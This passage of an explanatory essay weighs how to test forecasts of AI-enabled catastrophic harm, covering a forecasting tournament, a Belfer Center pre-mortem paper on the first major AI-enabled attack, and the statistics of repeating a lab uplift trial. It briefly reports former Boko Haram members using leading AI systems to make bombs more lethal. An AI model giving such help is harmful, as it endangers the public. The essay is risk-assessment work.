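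Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions are a poor test of foresight about extreme harm, because a forecaster who assumes that nothing dramatic will happen does well on them but would miss a catastrophe. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual forecast, as in other studies of pooling.

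If an analyst weighted experts by performance, as in Cooke's classical model, the weights would depend on which questions the analyst included. Superforecasters did better than domain experts at predicting the result of the laboratory trial but worse at predicting the speed of AI progress, and both questions bear on the risk of AI-enabled epidemics.

### Predicting how the first major attack happens

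Another approach is to make predictions about attacks much smaller than a pandemic. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. In his interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper defined "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack of that size is far more likely in the next few years than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, so these predictions should be testable sooner.

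Predictions of this kind could help in choosing mitigations. If the first major attack involves an open-weight model, stricter refusals in closed models would not have stopped it, and measures such as DNA screening or faster software repairs become more attractive. But a correct prediction about the route is little evidence of how often such attacks will happen or how much harm they will do. One attack is also only one observation, and nine predictions about it may not be independent. If several assume that the attackers will use an open-weight model, an error in that assumption could make them all wrong.

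Casper said in the interview that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This claim is hard to check because it excludes only well-safeguarded closed models, and after an attack, many people will conclude that the safeguards must have been poor. Someone would have to list the well-safeguarded models beforehand to make it testable. His forecast about open-weight cyber abilities by Christmas is easier to check because it has a date and researchers can run the same tests on open-weight and closed models.

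There may be no attack to score the predictions against for some time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who described using leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. According to the article, such cases have not yet reached the threshold of mass-casualty attacks. Even a bombing that reached it might not count, because the Belfer predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks, not conventional bombs. Investigators would also have to decide whether AI had enabled an attack by a group that was already killing people without it.

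Repeating the laboratory trial would check harm estimates more directly, since forecasters have already said what result they expect and what it would mean for the risk. After learning the first results, the panel surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were run again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 25% completed them with AI and 5% without, the panel's median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%. That risk can't be measured, but a repeat would show whether the forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

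In a group of 77, the difference between 7% and 11% is three people, which could easily be luck. The repeat would need about 360 participants with AI to tell the two rates apart reliably, nearly five times as many as in 2025.
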